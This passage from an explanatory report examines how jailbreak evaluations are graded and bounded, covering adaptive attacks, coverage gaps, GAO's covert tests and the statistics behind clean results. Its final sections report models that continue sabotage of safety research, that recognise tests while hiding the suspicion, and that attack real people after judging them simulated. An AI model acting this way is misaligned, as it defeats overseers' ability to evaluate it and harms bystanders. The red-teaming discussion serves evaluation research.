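Better graders need less correction, and breaking the decision into parts seems to help. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six graders on two sets of human-labelled replies. The best, JADES, splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers each one. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongREJECT's rubric came second on both. The JailbreakBench grader, which gives one overall verdict, was right on 85.5% of the second set, but only 64.7% of the successes it reported there were real. The team that built JADES also created the first set, but JADES also did best on the second.

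These results differ from those in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where graders did little better than chance against human labels, largely because the replies were different. *A Coin Flip for Safety* asked people to label only replies that one grader had already flagged as harmful, and they agreed with the grader on just 1,437 of 6,642. Those are the hardest cases, and they don't show how many successes the first grader missed. But strong attacks produce many hard cases, so a grader that is 90% accurate on a mixed set may do much worse in a real test.

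Using several graders has limited benefits. *MT-JailBench* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if three graders agree, which lowers the reported success rates, especially for attacks that researchers had scored with lenient graders. Requiring agreement removes false alarms but also discards real successes that one grader misses. When Erez and colleagues used their checker's verdicts as the reference, a majority vote of three language models was 88.1% accurate, while the best of the three alone was 89.3% accurate. Voting also can't remove mistakes that the graders share. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, graders were consistently wrong about some kinds of request even though they were nearly unanimous.

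Human labels are most useful where a grader gives different verdicts on the same reply. For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one person labelled 341 replies on which a grader's verdicts had differed over five runs. The person agreed with the grader's final verdict on 56% of them, no better than chance, compared with 79% of 80 replies on which all five runs had matched. Evaluators should still label a random sample, because the error rate on difficult replies alone would overstate the error rate for the whole test.

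Deciding whether an answer would work may take an expert. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who knows how to program can judge code, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. Experts are expensive, so it makes sense to show them mainly the replies that other graders have found relevant and detailed.

### When people disagree

All of these remedies treat human judgment as the standard, but people also disagree, and how much depends on the subject. Three annotators labelled each reply in Mu's first set, with agreement of 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For *DisaBench* (2026), which tests for harms to disabled people, agreement averaged only 0.31 on a similar scale. Annotators disagreed about 143 of 525 replies, and 17.5% of the rest were labelled harmful. A fifth person judged 57 of the disputed replies harmful, which brought the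 overall rate to 23.6%. That rate could have been as low as 13% with a more lenient judge or as high as 40% with a stricter one.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) attributes disagreements over safety labels to mistakes, unclear rules and differences in values. Training can reduce mistakes, and better instructions can settle unclear cases. In Bin Safi's study, some models asked how to steal card data explained how to protect it instead. A rule classifying such replies as evasions, not refusals, raised agreement among three graders on contested replies from 49% to 74%. It also raised the share of replies one grader counted as non-refusals by 8.9 points.

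Neither training nor clearer instructions will resolve a disagreement about values. If disabled people and other annotators disagree about whether a reply is demeaning, α, TPR and FPR all depend on whose judgment the evaluator adopts. The correction can estimate the success rate by one group's standard, but it can't determine which group's standard to use. This is a serious objection to reporting a single success rate for demeaning or hateful content. The objection is much weaker for nerve agent instructions, because people may disagree about whether the instructions are correct, but hardly anyone disputes that working instructions are harmful.

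## Attacks the test leaves out

Even a perfect grader can judge only the replies it receives, and those depend on which attacks the evaluators included. Coverage is the range of attacks in a test. It has at least seven dimensions, and a test can be thorough along one of them and empty along another. The assistant that must not reveal the murderers in detective novels can illustrate all seven:

| Dimension | What varies | A possible gap |
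|---|---|---|
| Technique | How the attacker words or structures the attack | The test includes role play but no disguised wording |
| Harm domain | What the attacker wants | Every request is about a murderer, and none is about a customer's address |
| Language | The language of the prompt and reply | Every prompt is in English, but the shop also has Polish customers |
| Medium | Text, images, sound or files | Readers can upload photographs of pages, but the test has no photographs |
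| Number of turns | One message or a conversation | Every attack is a single message |
| Tools and agents | What the model can read and do by itself | The assistant reads customer reviews, and nobody has tried hiding instructions in one |
| Deployed system | The bare model or the whole product | The evaluators tested the model without the website's filter |

Gaps like these are common. Cisco points out that three well-known benchmarks, HarmBench, MLCommons' AILuminate and TrustLLM, all stop after one message and one reply. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a finding that the usual benchmarks for agents include only two to four of six broad classes of prompt-injection technique.

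Covering each dimension separately is not enough either. A model may resist an attack in a long English conversation and in a single Swahili message, yet fail in a long Swahili conversation. Thirty techniques, 12 harm domains, ten languages, three media, two conversation lengths, tools on or off, and filters on or off make 86,400 combinations. Software testers with the same problem often settle for trying every pair of values together at least once. Here that would take at least 360 combinations, one for each pair of technique and harm domain. Those tests could catch a weakness that depends on language and conversation length, but might miss one that also requires a particular technique.

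### What an average cannot register

Let S be the set of techniques in a test, and let r be the success rate of each technique. If all the techniques count equally, then:

published rate = (sum of r over the techniques in S) / (number of techniques in S)

A technique that the benchmark omits does not affect the published rate. Suppose a benchmark contains nine techniques that each succeed 5% of the time, and omits a tenth that succeeds 90% of the time. The published rate is 5%. The developer could work for months to cut the tenth technique's success rate to 1%, and the published rate would still be 5%. Cutting the other nine to 2% instead would lower the published rate to 2%, although anyone who knows the tenth technique would still succeed 90% of the time. A company that wants a better score would therefore work on the nine techniques in the benchmark, even though fixing the tenth would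 be more useful.

If the benchmark had included all ten techniques, the rate would have been 13.5% at first and 4.6% after the repair of the tenth.

Leaving out techniques can only make a model's worst-case robustness look higher. Damianakis and Psounis therefore conclude that evaluators should report coverage alongside the attack success rate. They measure coverage as the share of techniques on a published list that succeeded at least once.

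They also cite a comparison of two ways of searching for attacks. The first reused whatever had already worked, and it succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. The second looked for new approaches, and it succeeded 40.0% of the time but found 81. A developer who relied on the first search because of its higher success rate would have learned of less than a third as many problems to fix.

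Their measure isn't enough on its own, because a low share of successful techniques can mean either that the model resisted them or that the attacker used them badly. Evaluators should also list the techniques they tried, including those that failed. The share also depends on how finely evaluators classify the techniques. The list that Damianakis and Psounis use has six classes at its broadest level and 132 entries at its finest. One success in each class would count as 100% coverage at the broadest level but could be under 5% at the finest. Any such list also leaves out techniques that nobody has thought of yet.

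### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Adding attacks can fill a gap in coverage, but the attacks in a fixed set still can't change in response to the safeguards. The people who built the safeguards may also have known exactly what the attacks were.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examines 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of them, the originally reported success rate for attackers was near zero. When the team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defence, the rate rose above 90% for most of them. Some of the attackers were programs that revised their attempts based on the results, and others were people in an online competition with more than 500 participants.

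Two of the defences add wording to the prompt to keep an agent on its user's task. The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Human contestants found 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on the other. Much the same kinds of attack worked with the added wording as without it. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so automatic grading errors are unlikely to explain the results.

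The size of the rise is harder to interpret, because some of it must come from extra effort rather than adaptation. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers plenty of computing power, whereas many of the original evaluations had used weak or unmodified attacks. The team also tested each defence by itself, while a company can combine several, so the 90% figure does not predict how often an attacker would succeed against a commercial product. The results can't be used to rank the 12 defences either, since the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each one. But they do show that a defence can stop nearly every attack in a fixed set and still fail almost every time against an attacker who adapts to it.

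Image-recognition researchers had learned this years earlier. They regularly broke defences published at leading conferences, often with variants of simple, well-known attacks. Nasr and colleagues think evaluations of language-model defences are now worse in this respect than image-recognition evaluations were a decade ago.

Adaptive attacks don't guarantee good coverage, however. In one test that Damianakis and Psounis cite, an adaptive attacker with 150 attempts broke Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios, while an attacker limited to a single kind of technique broke it in 64%. The less restricted attacker had apparently switched to other techniques before fully exploiting that one. Evaluators who use an adaptive program therefore still need to check what it tried.

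### Training to the test

A developer can train a model on a public attack set by pairing each prompt with a refusal and adding the pairs to the training data. This need not be dishonest, because attack prompts circulate in papers and on websites, and a developer who finds a list of known jailbreaks would be negligent to ignore it.

A model can learn to recognise the test prompts without getting better at recognising what they ask for. Suppose evaluators have 500 public attack prompts and 500 unpublished ones that use the same techniques in different words. Before training, a model replies safely to 60% of each set. After training on the public prompts, it replies safely to 98% of those and 62% of the unpublished ones. Attackers who change the wording would still succeed almost as often as before, despite the 38-point rise in the public score.

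One of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke comes close to this. Its designers tuned a protective instruction using earlier attacks and some newly generated ones. On HarmBench's harmful requests, an adaptive attacker got past the instruction 98% of the time. Nasr and colleagues conclude that such careful tuning can block a fixed set of inputs but doesn't generalise to new ones.

Training a model against a narrow set of attacks can make it more vulnerable to other attacks. Damianakis and Psounis describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on machine-generated attacks that mostly followed two templates. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also cite Anthropic's experience training a model to spot malicious instructions in the results of an agent's tools. Early versions would have shown an improvement on a test limited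 to tool results, but they became more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user had pasted in.

Training on known attacks is still worthwhile if the attacks are varied enough. According to research that Damianakis and Psounis cite, a model trained on a wider range of jailbreaking skills resists unfamiliar jailbreaks better, even when the amount of training data stays the same. So a higher score on a public set of attacks may mean that the model has become resistant to more than those attacks. Evaluators can check by keeping some attacks unpublished and comparing the model's scores on the two sets. The unpublished set needs some techniques that the public one lacks. Otherwise the comparison will show whether the model has memorised the wording of the public attacks, but not whether its resistance extends to other techniques.

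Attacks are also hard to keep secret, because an evaluator testing a closed model has to send the prompts to the developer's servers, and the developer could keep them. So an unpublished set of attacks is most trustworthy the first time an evaluator runs it on a company's models, unless the company has agreed not to store or train on the prompts.

### Single messages and conversations

Cisco compared attacks in single messages with attacks in longer conversations on 15 closed models. In May 2026, it reported results from 2,006 single-message prompts per model and 6,986 attacks in conversations, where the attacker could respond to what the model had written. Six of the models illustrate how different the two sets of results were:

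| Model | Success rate, single messages (%) | Success rate, conversations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2 | 88.3 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1 | 7.9 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6 | 28.9 |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast were nearly tied when attacked with single messages. In conversations, Nova 2 Lite had the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models and Grok had the highest. A buyer who saw only the single-message results would have had no reason to prefer either. The two rates differed by more than 15 points for eight models. Five of these did worse in conversations, and the other three, all from Amazon, did better.

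Cisco used different attacks in the two tests, which probably explains why attackers were less successful against the Amazon models when they had more turns. It deliberately included single-message prompts with high success rates, and the Amazon models may be especially weak against some of those. The conversations used other strategies, such as gradual escalation and rewording a request after a refusal. The study shows that the two tests rank models differently, but it can't show how much of any difference comes from the number of turns. An evaluator could measure that by giving an attacker the same goals and the same number of messages for each model, once as separate attempts and once as a conversation.

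Cisco sells this kind of testing, so it benefits if customers believe that ordinary benchmarks are inadequate. But with about 466 conversational attacks per model, in roughly 97 conversations, a change of 55 points like Gemini 3 Pro's is too large to be due to chance. The models' developers have since released newer ones, so the results are more useful as evidence about testing than as a guide to which model to buy.

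The same study shows how much the harm domain can matter. Across all the models, conversational attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time for bomb threats and 61.3% for murder. Cisco made only 54 attacks in the first category and 75 in the second, and the requests may not have been equally severe. Even so, evaluators who tested only bomb threats would have formed a very favourable impression of the models.

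Changing a setting had a similarly large effect. Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut the attack success rate in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. A customer would learn little from a published score for "Grok 4.1 Fast" without knowing which mode Cisco had tested.

### Four covert tests of deployed products

Cisco tested models without the system prompts and filters that a company may add to its product. GAO covertly tested the products themselves, running one test each on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in conversations where the testers could improvise. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), every product's safeguards reacted at some point, by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account, but the testers got past them each time with common techniques.

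According to Brinsa, a commentator on chatbot failures, GAO's testers began with prewritten prompts drawn from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies, and these failed on all four chatbots. The testers then wrote new messages in response to each chatbot's answers, and those worked on all four. If GAO had used only the prewritten prompts, it would have found no successful attacks. But the testers also spent longer on the improvised messages, so persistence may explain some of their success.

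Judging replies one at a time could have missed the problem as well. Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses to the testers and found that three, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. Yet GAO judged that the conversation as a whole had produced a viable plan. Both findings could be right, because an attacker can assemble a plan from many answers that each look acceptable. A test that grades only single replies can't detect this.

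GAO verified what it could through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that one of the experts was a bomb squad commander. GAO added in its summary of the report that the information was not new, but that the chatbots had combined it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. It concluded overall that the technology can be dangerous in its current state and that its misuse is a growing risk to national and economic security, as quoted in Mascaro's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026).

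Four tests are enough to support part of that. One successful attempt proves that a product can fail, and GAO had one for each of the four most-used products. But ABC News notes that GAO ran the experiment only once on each. If each attempt had only a 50% chance of succeeding, all four would still succeed one time in 16. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how often such an attempt would work, and no evidence of how a product would have handled the scenario it wasn't assigned. GAO warns that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Tests from a single spring also can't show that the risk is growing, which would take earlier results or other evidence.

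All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests. GAO's results can't confirm or refute this. Testers could resend the old messages, but they wrote those messages in response to answers that the updated products might no longer give.

### What a fixed set is still good for

A fixed set of attacks does not have this problem, because the attacks don't depend on the model's replies. It can set a minimum that every model should meet before release. FAR.AI ran this kind of check when it tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a jailbreak written for the previous model. Failing such a check proves that the model has a weakness anyone can exploit, but passing it is much less informative.

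Fixed sets can also show how a model changes over time. Suppose an old version fails on 60 of 500 prompts and its replacement fails on 45. The evaluator can compare the replies prompt by prompt and might find that the developer fixed 25 of the old failures and introduced ten new ones. Those ten would be a good place to start investigating. This comparison works only if the settings and the grader stay the same and the developer hasn't trained on the prompts. It also becomes useless once the set is saturated.

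Adaptive testing lacks much of this repeatability, so, as with red teaming, results from different times are hard to compare. Even if evaluators use the same attack program on a model and its successor, the two models will receive different attacks, and the program might do better or worse on another run. The program may also rely on a language model that has changed between the two tests. Human attackers are even harder to keep constant, because they learn from each test and get tired. Nasr and colleagues add that people differ in skill and that testing with many of them is expensive.

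Evaluators can recover some repeatability by fixing the procedure while letting the prompts vary. They can run the same version of the attack program several times on both the old and the new model, with the same limit on attempts and the same grader. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison between search methods. With the same query limit on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, their program found 47 vulnerabilities, while human experts found 12 and fixed templates found 18. The program had to cover all six of its failure categories and avoid repeating itself, which also addresses part of the coverage problem.

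That study involved only one model, so it doesn't show that such a program would rank several models consistently. Changing the attacker can also distort comparisons over time. GPT-OSS-20B had the same weaknesses throughout, but an evaluator who replaced the human experts with the program would have seen the number of vulnerabilities found almost quadruple. To tell a better attacker from a weaker model, the evaluator must run the new attacker on the old model as well. The evaluator can keep a copy of an open-weight model for this purpose, but can test an old version of a closed model only until the company withdraws it.

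Evaluators can also add the attacks that an adaptive test discovers to the fixed set and use them to check whether a repair lasts through later updates, although these attacks will be unfairly hard on the model they first broke. The developer will probably have trained against them by then, so a pass should count as evidence only about those attacks until someone has tried new ones.

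## What a test with no failures proves

If a model resists every attack in a test, however many there are, the result only limits how common failures can be. It doesn't prove that the model can't fail, because the next attack might work. A single reproduced failure does prove that the model can fail in that way, even if it has resisted many other attacks.

Repeating the attack matters because graders make mistakes. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of a reproduced failure by the chance that the procedure would report that failure in a model incapable of it. If that chance is 1%, the finding is about 100 times as likely with a model capable of the failure as with an incapable one. Even a very long run of tests with no failures does little to distinguish the two, because a capable model that fails rarely enough would probably pass too.

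### The rule of three

Suppose each prompt in a test has the same chance p of getting a harmful reply, independently of the others. As with repeated attempts, the chance that the model resists all n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sheet would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

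upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. For a model that resists all of them, the rule gives a bound of 0.58%, and the exact calculation gives 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. With 2,100 prompts, the bound would be 0.14%, or about 1 in 700.

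The 95% means that a model with a true failure rate above 0.57% would pass all 520 prompts less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.57%. The 0.57% is an upper bound, not an estimate, and the true rate could be zero.

If every request were like the test prompts, a service that receives a million requests a day could fail about 5,700 times daily and still be within this bound. Most requests to a real service are harmless, however. If one in 1,000 were an attack like those in the test, the bound would allow about six failures a day, or 2,100 a year. That rate might be tolerable for insulting replies, but not for working instructions for a chemical weapon. To lower the bound to one failure in a million attacks, evaluators would need about three million prompts without a failure.

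### How much a clean sheet should change someone's mind

Kaur also asks how much a test with no failures should sway someone who is unsure whether a model is safe enough. The answer depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of that result if the model is risky divided by its chance if the model is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 means it is strong evidence that the model is acceptable.

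Kaur's main example compares a risky model that fails on 0.1% of prompts with an acceptable one that fails on 0.05%. It uses a 50% reduction because that is the improvement safety reports most often claim. The risky model passes all 520 prompts with probability 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59%, and the acceptable one with probability 0.9995⁵²⁰, or 77%. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.77, so someone who initially thought the two models equally likely should still see a 44% chance that the model they tested is the risky one.

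The 59% is a problem by itself, because a model with a 0.1% failure rate will more likely than not show no failures. Cutting that chance to 5% takes 2,995 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100. For a failure rate of 1%, the same standard takes 299 prompts, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

The table applies Kaur's formulas to four pairs of rates. It gives the probability that the model has the higher rate in each pair, for someone who started at 50% and then saw the result of a 520-prompt test:

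| Failure rates compared | After a clean sheet | After exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% or 0.25% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

A test with no failures is strong evidence against common failures but almost none against rare ones. Kaur calculates that for failure rates above about 0.13%, finding no failures on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than finding a single failure, and uses this to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks.

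The calculation is correct but easy to misread. In the first two rows, one failure also counts in the model's favour, because a model would fail about five times in 520 prompts at a 1% failure rate and between two and three times at 0.5%. One failure counts against the model only when the higher rate is in a narrow range, from 0.13% to about 0.27%. In that range, a test with no failures would have been stronger evidence than a test with one.

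A likelihood ratio also compares only the two failure rates chosen for it. A model with a 1% failure rate would pass all 520 prompts 0.5% of the time, and one with a 0.5% rate would do so 7% of the time. Passing them all is surprising at either rate, so the real rate is probably lower than both. The choice of rates matters less when failures are rare. Even if the only alternative to a 0.1% failure rate were a rate of zero, passing all 520 prompts would only reduce the probability that the model has the 0.1% rate from 50% to 37%.

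How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts with even odds that a model is safe and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. This regulator should approve a release only if the likelihood ratio is 0.01 or lower. A test with no failures would have to cover 915 prompts if the risky failure rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

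Kaur treats 100,000 independent prompts as the practical maximum. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, halving the odds that the model is risky would take 138,629 prompts. Kaur concludes that evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks for harms this rare and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur acknowledges that nobody knows whether any real category of harm is that rare, so the conclusion is conditional. The maximum also depends on budget. A developer with its own computers could automatically generate many more prompts, but they would probably not be independent.

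Showing that one model is safer than another takes more prompts than showing that a model rarely fails. Evaluators would need about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, they would have a 23% chance.

### Prompts that share a template

Test builders often write a few dozen templates and fill each with different details. Such similar prompts tend to succeed or fail together, and survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

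effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones. With 25 per template, the divisor is 3.4 and they count as about 153. If the correlation were 1, 520 prompts from 52 templates would count as only 52, and the upper bound would be 5.6% instead of 0.57%.

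Using 274 in the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1.1%. Kaur warns against this shortcut because the design effect is an approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which some templates are more dangerous than others. For 52 templates of ten prompts and a correlation of 0.1, that model gives a bound of about 0.82%. The shortcut is therefore too pessimistic here, although ignoring the templates would produce a bound that is too low.

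Sampling several replies to the same prompt raises the same difficulty. Kaur discusses an old example, the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful replies to four of 328 prompts. The 95% interval for the share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had taken five replies per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of them were harmful. If Anthropic counted a prompt when at least one reply was harmful, the rate per reply was between 0.24%, if each of the four prompts had one harmful reply, and 1.2%, if all five replies to each were harmful. Users receive individual replies, so the rate per reply is closer to what matters in use.

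Even a large set of unrelated prompts supports a bound only for prompts of the same kind. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 messages that people had sent to chatbots, and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to those messages. Most of the messages came from ordinary users, so this doesn't show that the benchmarks differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. Without one, applying the bound to real attackers means assuming that their prompts are of the same kind as the test prompts, which nobody has checked. The bound also doesn't cover types of attack that the test leaves out.

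### Campaigns and positive controls

According to Kaur, a hundred messages in an adaptive campaign are one trial, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones. A second trial requires another attacker or a fresh run of the attack program, with nothing carried over from the first. Counting each message as a trial would make the evidence look far stronger than it is. If one specialist sent 520 messages in a week and never broke the model, the rule of three would give the same 0.57% upper bound on the failure rate as for 520 independent prompts, even though there had been only one trial.

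For a campaign, Kaur replaces the failure rate with two probabilities. Let q₁ be the chance that the campaign breaks a weak model, and q₀ the chance that it breaks an acceptably robust one. If the campaign fails, then:

likelihood ratio = (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

Suppose an adversarial campaign would break 90% of weak models and 10% of robust ones. A weak model is then 0.11 times as likely as a robust one to survive it (0.1/0.9), so someone who gave a model a 50% chance of being weak should lower that to 10% if it survives. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. If the campaign would instead break 85% of robust models, the ratio would be 0.67 (0.1/0.15), and the chance that a surviving model is weak would fall only to 40%. Surviving five such campaigns would lower it to 12%, which is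 slightly weaker evidence than surviving one campaign of the first kind. If the campaign would break 90% of both weak and robust models, surviving any number of them would leave the chance at 50%.

An attack that breaks nearly everything can therefore be a poor way to tell weak models from robust ones. Kaur's probabilities are illustrative and don't describe any real campaign. In the last comparison, where the attackers normally break 85% of robust models, five failures in a row against an ordinary robust model would happen less than 1 time in 10,000. An evaluator who saw this should suspect that the model is far more robust than either of the two in the comparison, or that something went wrong with the attacks.

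The evaluator can check for the second possibility by running the same campaign on a positive control, a model known to have the weakness. The share of runs that break the control is also an estimate of q₁. When FAR.AI tried an old jailbreak on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the previous model was close to a positive control. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests detect the weakness in those models.

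A few control runs give only a rough estimate of q₁. If nine of ten campaigns break the control, the best estimate is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 55% to almost 100%. At 55%, with q₀ still at 10%, the ratio for a failed campaign is 0.5 instead of 0.11. Estimating q₀ is harder, because it requires a model that everyone agrees is robust enough. An evaluator who can't measure q₀ can cautiously assume the highest plausible value.

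A model can pass a test for sabotage under one procedure and fail under another. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI laboratory while evaluators look for attempts to undermine safety research. In later tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found no model that began sabotage without prompting. But it found differences when it tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did.

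### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Kaur's limits apply to tests that record only whether each prompt succeeded. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each prompt by estimating its probability of success, which they call its elicitation probability. If a model refuses a prompt 999 times in 1,000, a single try will almost certainly end in a refusal, but the prompt is still more dangerous than one the model always refuses. The researchers estimate the elicitation probability by collecting many replies or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful answer.

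They then look at the most dangerous prompts in the test and forecast how dangerous the worst prompt would be in a much larger set. Here is an invented example, in which a probability of 0.01%, or 10⁻⁴, has an exponent of 4:

| How rare the prompt is | Chance of a harmful reply | Exponent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 4 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 3 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.56% | 2.25 | Forecast |
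| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% | 1.69 | Forecast |

The exponent falls by a quarter between the two measured rows, and the forecast assumes that it will fall by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase. The real method fits this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test. It gives each prompt a score of −log(−log p), where p is its elicitation probability, and fits a straight line:

log(share of prompts with at least this score) = a × score + b

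To forecast the worst of 100,000 prompts, the researchers set the share to 1/100,000, solve for the score and convert it back into a probability. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, gives reasons to expect such a line for many kinds of data, though not all.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole distribution of prompts. Forecasts that are too low are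 more dangerous than those that are too high, because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 0.1% would count as close if the truth were 1%. The average error across all the settings was even larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by more than three on average. Most of these large misses must have involved tiny probabilities, however, because the forecasts were off by less than two percentage points on average.

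The same measurements also give the chance of at least one harmful reply during a whole deployment, if the formula for repeated attempts is applied with a separate probability for each prompt. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous. For example, if each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%. A developer who looked only for effective jailbreaks would miss this risk.

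The forecasts assume that later prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers won't adapt. Someone who invents a new kind of jailbreak violates both assumptions. The forecasts also assume that the ten highest results already show the pattern that the rest will follow, but a different sample might have produced a different line. Most of the tests used a particular sentence or keyword as a stand-in for useful instructions. A smaller, more realistic test used whole replies, and in 75% of cases the researchers correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. That test required at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts. All the models date from 2024, and the simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, far smaller than a commercial service.

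Forecasting replaces some of the missing prompts with an assumption about how danger is spread among prompts, so there is still a limit on what a small test can prove. The method seems most useful for ordinary accidents and unsophisticated misuse, where last month's requests are a fair guide to next month's. It would be risky to rely on it for the worst attacks by a determined group.

### When the model suspects a test

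All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, threatens this assumption and has become common. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for the previous model, but mentioned its suspicion in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An evaluator who searched the replies for such remarks would have missed nearly all the cases in which the model recognized a test. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports similar abilities in two models from other companies, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

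AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of episodes in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider that possibility without believing it, and neither the thought nor the belief necessarily changes what the model does.

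Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. An automated investigator examined the model's internal activity during simulated conversations, and a grader scored the evidence that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. The evidence was strong enough to count in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the influence was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse. The objection is fair, because a reader needs to know both the size and the direction of the influence to correct the test results.

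Some evidence suggests that models look better than they are when they know they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. But awareness can also make models look worse, because a model that thinks nobody can get hurt may take risks in a test that it would avoid elsewhere. During a security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the test. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated.

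Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In the recreated tests, Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Failures are therefore even more informative compared with clean results, which may only show that the model behaves well when it suspects a test.

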